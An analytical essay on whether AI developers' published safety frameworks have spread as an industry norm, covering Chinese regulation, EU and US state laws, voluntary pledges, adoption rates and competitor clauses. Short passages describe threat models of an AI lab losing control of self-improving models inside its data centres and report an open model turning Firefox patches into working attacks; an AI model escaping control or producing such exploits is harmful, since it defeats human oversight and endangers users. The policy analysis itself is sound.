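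The Chinese state sometimes does safety testing that Western companies largely do themselves. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute, reported on fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. It judged two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could use a model to produce complete attack code, a danger that most Western safety frameworks also cover.

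Chinese officials can also act fast, without relying on voluntary action by companies. In early 2026, when an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread through the country's technology companies and local governments, central regulators soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned enterprises over data security concerns.

Voluntary frameworks have proved easy to weaken. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped earlier promises to pause. Zhang and colleagues cite Anthropic's retreat as a reason to put such promises into binding rules. A Chinese developer that had waited for the government to act could use the same evidence to defend its decision.

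The less charitable reading is that the companies defer to the state and publish almost nothing that outsiders can check. Concordia AI found that only three of the thirteen Chinese developers it surveyed had published results of risk evaluations. The other ten may have run tests without publishing the results, as DeepSeek apparently did, but customers, foreign governments and rival companies have to take most of these developers on trust.

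The reviewers gave harsh grades despite knowing about Chinese conditions. The institute gave its panel a summary of Chinese regulation so that reviewers wouldn't judge companies by Western habits alone, and the panel included Yi Zeng, who founded an AI safety institute in Beijing. The reviewers thought that Chinese regulation had raised the grades of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek more than the companies' voluntary efforts had.

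Which of the two readings is right depends on what regulators do in private. If officials test every major model for weapons knowledge and loss of control, and can block the ones that fail, a company's published framework is partly redundant. If they mostly check for forbidden content, deferring to them leaves the largest risks to each company's discretion.

Zhang and colleagues are the most useful source on this point because most of them work at Chinese universities and they are sympathetic to the Chinese system. They find that existing rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. They recommend that regulators require catastrophic-risk evaluations and safety frameworks, which they think would fit well into prevention and early warning, the first two phases of China's emergency planning.

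For now, the alternative route is more a plan than a working substitute, because the state has not yet written most of the rules on catastrophic risk that a company would defer to. That could change, since Chinese guidance has sometimes become mandatory standards and the Governance Framework already describes the relevant dangers.

### Why companies hold out

The table groups the companies by their most likely reason for not publishing a framework. No company has given its reason, so every entry is an inference, though the one for Mistral draws on statements by its chief executive.

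| Company | Promised a framework | Most likely reason | Evidence for the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01.AI | Yes | Lost interest in the frontier | Founder's decision to stop pursuing the largest models |
| Inflection AI | Yes | Lost interest in the frontier | Loss of most staff and a turn to business services |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Yes | Lost interest in the frontier, or limited capacity | Smaller models since 2023 |
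| Mistral AI | Yes | Rejects the premise of catastrophic risk | Mensch's statements about fear and his rivals |
| Z.ai | Yes | Relies on the state | Reviewers' criticism and its signature of Chinese commitments |
| MiniMax | Yes | Possibly relies on the state | Home country only |
| DeepSeek | No | Relies on the state | Chinese commitments and unpublished tests |
| Alibaba | No | Relies on the state | Chinese commitments |
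| ByteDance, Moonshot, Tencent | No | Unknown | None beyond ByteDance's signature of Chinese commitments |
| Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, Reflection AI | No | Unknown | None |

01.AI and Inflection matter least. They no longer train frontier models, so they are not really holdouts, and their missing frameworks endanger nobody. Still, they could publish the frameworks they promised, as Nvidia did even though it has no frontier models.

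Mistral promised a framework in May 2024 and has neither delivered it nor withdrawn the promise. Its objections may explain why it doesn't want a framework, but not why it made the promise or has left it open.

Limited capacity is a weak excuse for almost every developer on the list. Magic, a small start-up, published a policy in 2024. METR offers example drafts, including one for companies that have not reached the frontier, and invites developers to get in touch. Chinese companies can use the Shanghai template. Running the tests properly takes specialists and money, but one person could write a modest framework in a few weeks. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai already employ people who do related work.

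Of the four reasons, reliance on the state is the hardest to overcome by example, because no Chinese developer has published a framework in spite of it. A Chinese company has no close competitor to follow and would gain little at home by being first. It might even seem presumptuous to announce its own limits on catastrophic risk before the government had set any. This last point is speculation, but if it is right, praise or criticism from abroad won't change much, while a request from a Chinese regulator could lead several companies to publish frameworks at once.

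## Whether peer pressure or law drives adoption

Chinese developers may be waiting for a regulator to ask them for safety frameworks, and Western developers may be similar. In a cascade, a company publishes a framework because its peers have and it would look bad without one. But a company may also publish because a government asked it to or because the law requires it.

If law is the main cause, companies should publish and change frameworks around legal deadlines, and most companies outside the law's reach should not publish one. If peer pressure is the main cause, some companies with no legal duty should publish anyway, and other companies should press the holdouts to do the same. No law in force required a safety framework until August 2025, so we can compare what companies did before and after that date.

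### The European code

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. A company whose model poses a "systemic risk" must test the model, reduce the risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

The Act doesn't explain in detail how to do any of this, so the European Commission had independent experts write a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which came out in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act either way. Signatories get a recognized way to show that they comply, while other companies have to convince the regulator by other means.

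Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories must write a document much like the ones that companies promised in Seoul. They must define tiers of risk, decide which risks they will accept, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. They must give the full text to the EU's AI Office, but they only have to publish a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

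Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, complaining that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta had already published a safety framework by then, so it was objecting to the code rather than to frameworks in general.

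The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Three American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to write a safety framework, publish it on their websites and follow it. The framework must cover the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, the security of its model weights, its use of outside assessors and its internal oversight. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

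The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. Under the Seoul commitments, such a failure risked only bad publicity. However, the law also gives companies an incentive to make vague promises, which are harder to break than precise ones.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*).

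Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

| Rule | In force | Whom it binds | Must the company publish its framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Providers of models that pose a systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 training operations) | No, signatories give it to the AI Office and publish a summary only where necessary |
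| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations with over $500 million in annual revenue | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Yes |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Yes, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $300 million in Europe, while a Californian fine of $1 million would be 0.01% of its revenue. The Californian law therefore probably depends on embarrassment too. If the attorney general sued, customers and investors would learn that the company had broken its own safety rules, which could cost it much more than the fine.

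### Frameworks written for regulators

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic said it would use the framework to comply with SB 53, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy.

Law clearly explains the first document, but it can't easily explain the second. No law required Anthropic to have a second policy, so if it had cared only about compliance, it could have retired the older one. Instead it released a new version two months later, though that version was weaker in one important respect because it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally.

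xAI's timing points more strongly to law. The company missed two deadlines that had no legal force. On 31 July 2025 it announced that it would sign the EU's safety chapter, and on 20 August it published its final framework. The next version came out two days before SB 53 took effect, and another took effect about a month before European enforcement began. Any one of these dates could be a coincidence, and the August framework may have been nearly ready anyway. Taken together, though, they suggest that xAI finishes its paperwork when a regulator is about to look for it.

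The Future of Life Institute also found that, as American and European compliance deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks. The institute added that these sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions.

All five already had a framework or at least a draft before any of these laws took effect. So far the laws have changed what existing adopters write but have not visibly added new adopters. SB 53 could hardly have raised the total much, because it applies only to large companies at the frontier, and nearly all the American ones had already published frameworks.

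The laws may still be preventing a decline. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it argued that the bill would make existing practice mandatory, and that without a requirement, developers would be increasingly tempted to cut back their safety programmes to compete. Anthropic had an interest in binding its rivals to something it already did, but its prediction held up fairly well, including at Anthropic itself. By the summer of 2026, four leading companies had weakened or dropped their promises to pause, and some had made their safeguards conditional on what competitors did. None of the four withdrew its framework. SB 53 now prohibits the companies it covers from doing so, but it lets them weaken their commitments if they publish the change and give a reason.

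### Adopters without a duty and holdouts with one

No company on METR's list had a legal duty to publish when its first framework or draft appeared, so a legal requirement can't explain the initial adoption. But eight of the twelve had promised governments a framework, and most of those published close to the Paris deadline. A public request with a set date seems to have driven much of the adoption.

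Companies may also have been preparing for laws that didn't yet exist. EU lawmakers agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and the first draft of the code, in November 2024, already called for a safety and security framework. California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required large developers to write safety protocols, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. A company drafting a framework that winter could reasonably have expected some version of it to become compulsory.

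Magic is the best candidate for adoption through peer influence. It published its framework in mid-2024, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs. It had made no promise to any government at that point, and its revenue was below the thresholds that American states later adopted. But its founders may have been worried about catastrophic risk, which would make Magic another norm entrepreneur instead of a follower. Even if Magic did follow its peers, one small start-up is weak evidence of a cascade.

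Mistral is the most revealing holdout because it is subject to European law and still hasn't published a safety framework. It trained Large 4 on 3,800 processors. If each performed 10^15 useful operations a second, a plausible rate for recent Nvidia chips, together they would pass the EU's threshold in about a month and California's in about ten months. Large 4 is therefore probably subject to the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models, but the EU's code lets Mistral satisfy the regulator without publishing a framework. California's law does require publication, but it may not cover Large 4.

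The laws also leave out most Chinese holdouts. Z.ai and MiniMax each earned far less than $500 million in 2025. Alibaba earns far more than that but has not disclosed whether any of its models passed 10^26 operations. DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, took an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. This estimate follows the usual rule of thumb, which is to multiply the model's 37 billion active parameters by its 14.8 trillion training tokens (fragments of text) and by six. DeepSeek's newer models may have crossed the European threshold. If so, the AI Act applies to those it offers in Europe, whether or not it signs the code.

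Because of these gaps, no holdout has clearly faced a legal duty to publish, so the holdouts are a weak test of what law can do. They are a better test of peer pressure, which doesn't depend on legal thresholds. Every holdout could see that its largest Western competitors had frameworks, but this didn't lead any holdout to publish one.

### Law as part of a cascade

Evidence that law matters is consistent with the theory of norm cascades. Finnemore and Sikkink write that putting a norm into specific rules often helps it to cascade, but that this isn't necessary and can happen after the cascade has begun. Women's suffrage, for example, was already tipping when governments in the Americas set up the first intergovernmental body on women's issues in 1928.

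SB 53 fits this account quite well. Legislators took a practice that a few companies had started and others had copied, and made it a legal requirement with a penalty. The existing frameworks made the law easier to pass, because supporters could point out that the leading developers already did most of what it required. If the norm helped produce the law and the law then holds companies to the norm, adoption can't easily be attributed to just one of them.

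The theory requires more than obedience to the law, though, because in a cascade, companies that have adopted the norm think worse of those that haven't, and act on it. A company that publishes only to avoid a fine will write whatever the statute requires and stop when the statute goes away. Statutes in the United States could go away. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Congress has already tried to override state AI laws and that President Trump opposes federal legislation. If Congress overrode the state laws and companies kept their frameworks anyway, that would be much better evidence of a norm than anything available now.

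### What the 2023 pledges achieved

In 2023, before Seoul, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including on security testing, protection of model weights and watermarking. Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised to keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force. The White House set no penalties and no system for checking compliance.

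*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76%. The whole team discussed the rest.

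The average score was 53%. Ten of the sixteen companies also signed the Seoul commitments, so we can compare how they did on the two sets of promises.

| Company | Score on the 2023 commitments | On METR's list of published frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes |
| Google | 77% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes |
| Amazon | 67% | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | Yes |
| IBM | 53% | No |
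| Nvidia | 50% | Yes, without capability thresholds |
| Cohere | 43% | Yes, without capability thresholds |
| Inflection AI | 37% | No |

The six companies with the highest scores all published frameworks with capability thresholds, and none of the other four did. The same companies seem to keep, or at least document, their promises, while the others do less each time. This suggests a pledge mostly shows which companies were already inclined to act and does little to change the rest.

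The top six companies were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. Peer influence could explain this, since the forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies keep such commitments. But its members are also among the richest and most closely watched companies in the industry, and four of them founded the forum because they were already interested in safety.

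Companies did best where a promise cost them little. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues put down to market forces. The average for watermarking was 92%, but half of the companies made no audio or visual models and had nothing to watermark. On protecting model weights, eleven companies scored zero and the average was only 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, which can't be right, because five companies scored above zero and none scored more than 66.7%.)

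A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of action, though the company may still have acted. Most of the commitments didn't require disclosure, and a company has good reasons not to describe its security in detail. The high scores are just as hard to interpret, because nobody knows what OpenAI would have done without the pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies that make them, and open to public verification. Anyone can check whether a company kept the Seoul promise to publish a framework. That may help to explain why eight companies published their first framework after making the promise, even though there was no penalty for breaking it.

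### The pledges of autumn 2026

Developers signed or helped to write three more sets of pledges between September and December 2026. If peer pressure had been building since Paris, these pledges should have included a request for companies' frameworks, or at least have been embarrassing for companies without one.

Six companies signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the end of September, after a meeting with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, give their oversight staff enough authority, hire outside evaluators, and have an independent board committee review their progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Duball found no enforcement mechanism.

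The companies have since agreed on dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by the end of January 2027, when the companies also "aim" to hold the board review. These commitments are more precise than most of those made in 2023, because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing any work, and LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what happens to a company that misses a deadline.

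In November, President Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text, reproduced in full in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They must also be able to shut down models "within their control", which excludes copies of open models that other people have downloaded. Developers, researchers and governments promise to build a common framework for evaluating models and managing risk. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc pointed out that it sets no shared limits on risk.

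The Dumfries House Principles followed on 4 December. They came out of talks that King Charles opened in Scotland in September and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, continued in private. The ten principles include "prudence at the frontier is common sense" and a call for AI to be safe, honest and transparent by design. The foundation explains in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) that it did not intend to prescribe a regulatory system.

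*King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the principles have no list of signatories, and the foundation names only companies whose staff took part. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls several companies signatories, but the table follows the foundation's account.

| Company | White House commitment | Paris Call | Named in the Dumfries House talks | Published framework on METR's list |
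|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Signed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Signed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Signed | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | Signed | No | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | No | Signed | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Signed | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | Signed | No | No |
| Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Synthesia | No | Signed | No | No |

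(Stan lists SpaceX where Duball lists xAI. Stanciuc counts a tenth company in Paris, Sakana AI, which is missing from the Dutch government's list.)

Neither the White House commitment, as Duball and Stan describe it, nor the Paris Call requires each developer to publish a safety framework. The headings of the Dumfries House Principles don't mention one either. Each heading has practical recommendations under it, but the examples in Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) concern other matters, such as letting people appeal to a human when AI is involved in serious decisions about them.

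All six companies that signed in Washington already had frameworks, so that pledge put no pressure on a holdout. The Paris Call was a better opportunity to apply pressure, because it praises the Seoul commitments and one of its signatories, Mistral, had been in breach of them for 21 months. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI had kept the promise that Mistral broke, but they signed alongside it. Someone may have raised the matter in private, but signing gave Mistral credit for good intentions, and the declaration did not require the missing framework. Campaigners against land mines would be very unlikely to have let a government that was still laying mines sign a second declaration praising the treaty.

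Companies' signatures also track invitations from heads of state more closely than they track what peers do. A president or a king hosted each of the three. Google and Meta signed in Washington but not in Paris, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, so the example of their closest rivals wasn't enough to persuade them. The United States didn't sign in Paris either, which may have made it easier for the two companies to stay out. No Chinese developer is among the companies named in any of the three.

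In September, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the three companies were considering a self-regulatory body for safety standards. Such a body could define a minimum framework and publicly name members that fall short, which the Seoul commitments did not provide for. It would have much less influence over companies that never joined.

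Companies watch each other. Within days of one another earlier in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute notes that each endorsement depends on several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. None of the companies has offered to go first, and in Granovetter's model they have very high thresholds.

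## Whether enough developers, and the critical ones, adopted

Finnemore and Sikkink's hypothesis gives two tests for whether a norm has tipped. At least about a third of the actors must have adopted it, and these adopters must include the critical ones, without which the norm can't achieve its purpose. Safety frameworks pass the first test on most ways of counting. The second is harder, partly because the leading adopters have begun to make their promises depend on what other companies do.

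### The share of adopters

Twelve of the twenty signatories (60%) have published a framework. The list is official and therefore easy to count, but it is a poor sample of the industry. It includes companies that have given up on frontier models and leaves out Alibaba and DeepSeek. Companies that have promised to publish a framework are also more likely to do so than those that haven't.

Five of the nine companies in the 2026 AI Safety Index, or 56%, had adopted a framework. The Future of Life Institute chose companies that had released the most capable models, or had once done so and were still investing in new ones. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, which may be why Mistral qualified, and it kept DeepSeek as an exception. Without Mistral and DeepSeek, the share would be five of seven, or 71%.

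*How far behind is open-source AI?*, a running comparison of open and closed models, names two companies outside the index, Moonshot and MiniMax, as close followers of the frontier. Adding them to the nine companies in the index lowers the share to five of eleven. This wider list leaves out Amazon and Microsoft, which have frameworks but appear in neither source. Including them would raise the share to seven of thirteen, or 54%.

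The widest group in the table consists of the twenty signatories and eight other developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent, Reflection AI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines. The counts of thresholds and promises to halt come from METR's December 2025 comparison.

| Group | Any framework | Thresholds and a promise to halt development or deployment | Thresholds and a promise to halt both |
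|---|---|---|---|
| 20 signatories | 12 (60%) | 9 (45%) | 6 (30%) |
| 9 companies in the 2026 index | 5 (56%) | 5 (56%) | 4 (44%) |
| 11 companies at or close behind the frontier | 5 (45%) | 5 (45%) | 4 (36%) |
| 28 signatories and other developers | 12 (43%) | 9 (32%) | 6 (21%) |

Adoption is above a third in all four groups if any framework counts. It falls below a third among the signatories and in the widest group if a framework must also include a promise to halt both development and deployment, as the Seoul commitments require.

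Even those figures are now too high. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, which leaves five signatories, or 25%, with both promises. A stricter count would also exclude OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, because the index's reviewers think all three have weakened or voided their promises. That would leave only G42 and Microsoft, neither of which the index covers.

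### After the first third

G42 was probably the seventh of the twenty signatories to publish a framework, on about 6 February 2025, which took the share past a third. Microsoft published the seventh framework with capability thresholds on 8 February. By METR's count, fewer than seven frameworks have ever promised to halt both development and deployment.

Adoption did not accelerate on its own after February 2025, as it should have if that month was a tipping point. Five more companies published a framework or a draft by the end of March, but all five had promised to do so by the Paris summit. Adoption then stopped, and GovAI still counted twelve companies in February 2026. At the pace before February 2025, about one new framework every four months, about three more companies should have published by then.

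A defender of the cascade theory could fairly argue that five of the eight remaining signatories were no longer real candidates to adopt a framework. 01.AI and Inflection had left the frontier, the Technology Innovation Institute's models had shrunk, and IBM and Samsung had published documents on related subjects. But that doesn't explain why Mistral, Z.ai and MiniMax hadn't adopted one, or why no developer outside the group of signatories had. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot all train large models and had made no promise, so they are the kind of developer a cascade should have reached.

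Companies that already had frameworks wrote more documents. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. This may deepen OpenAI's own adoption, but it doesn't increase the number of developers with frameworks.

### Which developers are critical

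A developer is critical if it could still cause the kind of catastrophe that frameworks are meant to prevent, even if every other developer had a good framework and followed it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind clearly meet this definition, because dangerous abilities tend to appear in their models first. All three have frameworks. The harder cases are companies that trail these three by some months and release their own models' weights.

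Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one capability index. On that index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That gap is about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other measures of the lag differ. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the recent lag at two to three and a half months, while Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates six to seven months for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The private benchmarks may be more accurate, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, but even the private benchmarks show a lag of less than a year.

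Most of the close followers are Chinese. In July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that, by Moonshot's own account, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. Mistral Large 4 is nearly level with GLM-5.3 on one index of coding ability, so Europe's lag behind the frontier may be similar to China's.

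A lag of a few months matters less than it might, because danger mostly doesn't depend on being ahead of everyone else. For instance, OpenAI defines one of its biological thresholds by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. A model that reaches this level six months after OpenAI's gives the novice the same help.

OpenAI can block requests, ban users or withdraw a model, but a company loses all these options for any model whose weights it has released.

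In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a model that trails the frontier, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update containing them. It did so for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model, and its developer still hasn't published the safety framework it promised in 2024.

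OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after concluding that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. If open models continue to trail by six or seven months in that field, people could download a model with similar abilities by about March or April 2027. This is a rough extrapolation from an average, and the company that builds such a model might not release its weights. If it does release them, OpenAI's safeguards will have delayed the danger by about half a year.

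For open models, the norm achieves its purpose only if every developer that can build a dangerous model adopts it. If only one holdout, say Z.ai, published an excellent framework and withheld a dangerous model, someone who wanted such a model could wait for DeepSeek or Moonshot to release one.

### The case for counting only the leaders

Frameworks at three or four leading companies arguably cover most of the risk. If these companies detect a dangerous ability half a year before open models have it and give defenders early access, software companies can fix many flaws before an open model can exploit them. Companies that test their models and publish the results also give governments a warning.

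Some dangers may arise only at the most advanced AI developers. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that seem likely to have doubled the pace of AI progress. A company with such a model might improve its systems so quickly that a rival four months behind could no longer keep up. It could then lose control of its models inside its own data centres, before it released anything. For these dangers, the frameworks that mattered would be those of the few companies able to build such a model first.

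Leading developers can also slow their followers down by guarding against distillation, a cheap way to build a capable model by training it on the output of a better one. xAI's framework includes measures against large-scale copying of its models' reasoning for distillation. If the leading companies all protected their models well, the holdouts might fall further behind.

I find this argument fairly convincing for automated research and loss of control. It is much weaker for misuse, especially for biological weapons, because there is no equivalent of a software update for a new pathogen. Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot and Z.ai are among the companies that make the strongest open models, and none of them is on METR's list of companies with a framework. So the developers that are critical for risks at the frontier have adopted the norm, but many of those that are critical for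 misuse have not.

### Competitor clauses

Holdouts also affect what adopters promise, because a competitor clause lets a developer relax or reconsider a safeguard if its rivals don't apply a comparable one.

The framework OpenAI published in April 2025 includes a clause allowing the company to lower its safeguards in a field if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that field without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously" confirm that this has happened. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause that same month.

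These conditions are weakest when a holdout is most reckless. Suppose a company releases the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, without any safeguards. OpenAI's model would then add little to the danger, because the same help is available free elsewhere, and almost any safeguard would be more protective than none. The announcement is the only condition that would still be much of a burden on OpenAI.

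Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes a similar allowance in its ordinary rules for judging risk. When people could misuse a model in dangerous ways, the company considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if rival models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It may also accept weaker security than it recommends if that security at least matches what others apply to similar models. Google DeepMind warns that some of its measures will protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection."

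Anthropic's clause used to work much like OpenAI's, in that Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them because of other developers. According to GovAI, the first version of its policy, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second, in 2024, broadened this to any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

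Since version 3.0, Anthropic has done the reverse for its most demanding measures. It starts from a lower level and promises more only in certain circumstances. The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and describes three of them:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate the work of a top research team, and no rival will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic believes it has lost its lead.
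- **All relevant competitors are careful.** If there is strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection and delay if necessary.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could introduce it at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

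The second promise requires evidence about all competitors, so a single competitor can cancel it. If a company has a highly capable model and publishes nothing about its safety, Anthropic can hardly have strong evidence that the company is careful. Anthropic has therefore not promised to delay in a close race with one secretive rival, though it says it would "strongly consider" a pause in such cases too. It has also retained some promises that don't depend on anyone else, including its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons.

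Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced its first framework in April 2026, by contrast has no explicit competitor clause. It compares each model with similar ones, including other companies', but doesn't give a rival's carelessness as a reason for Meta to lower its own standards. Meta did loosen its framework in a different way. According to the change log, the response to a model at the critical threshold changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

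This is less serious than it sounds, because Meta still says it will continue development only if it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The new version is also stricter in one way, because most of its thresholds now depend on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, so a model can meet them even if a rival's is just as dangerous. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the update "more rigorous", which is partly true.

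The Future of Life Institute cited these clauses and revisions in finding that all four companies have weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Another criticism was that all the developers now excuse themselves from applying their frameworks strictly when competitors don't, which encourages a race to the bottom. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. That may explain their severe language, but the changes appear in the companies' own documents.

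GovAI had warned that other companies might use Anthropic's update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Meta released its new version six weeks after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind released its own ten days after that. The timing is only weak evidence that they were following Anthropic, because OpenAI's clause was almost a year old by then, and Google DeepMind had already written in September 2025 that the whole field would have to adopt the security it recommended for its highest research threshold.

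### How one holdout can set off a withdrawal

A simple case with two developers, A and B, shows the logic of a competitor clause. Each can either restrain itself, by delaying a dangerous model until it is safe, or race ahead. The numbers below are invented and represent everything a company cares about, including its profits and its chances of avoiding a catastrophe.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
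|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by matching B's choice. If B restrains itself, A gets 4 by restraining itself too and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining itself. Both companies would prefer mutual restraint, but if both are racing, neither gains by stopping alone.

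A's choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. Let p be the probability that B restrains itself. A expects 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so restraint is better only if p is above two-thirds. If A thinks the chances are even, it expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races even though it would have preferred a safer world.

More competitors make this harder. Suppose restraint benefits A only if every rival also shows restraint, and the rivals decide independently. A has ten rivals in the list of eleven leading developers, so it would have to be about 96% sure that each one will show restraint to be two-thirds sure that they all will.

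Suppose the original pair, A and B, both have frameworks with competitor clauses, while a holdout, H, has no framework and doesn't intend to wait. When H releases a powerful model without safeguards, A relaxes its own safeguards to stay competitive. B might have tolerated one careless rival, but now it has two, so it relaxes its safeguards too. If H later publishes a framework, A and B don't automatically restore their safeguards. Each is waiting for the other to go first, so the safeguards can stay relaxed permanently even though H held out only temporarily.

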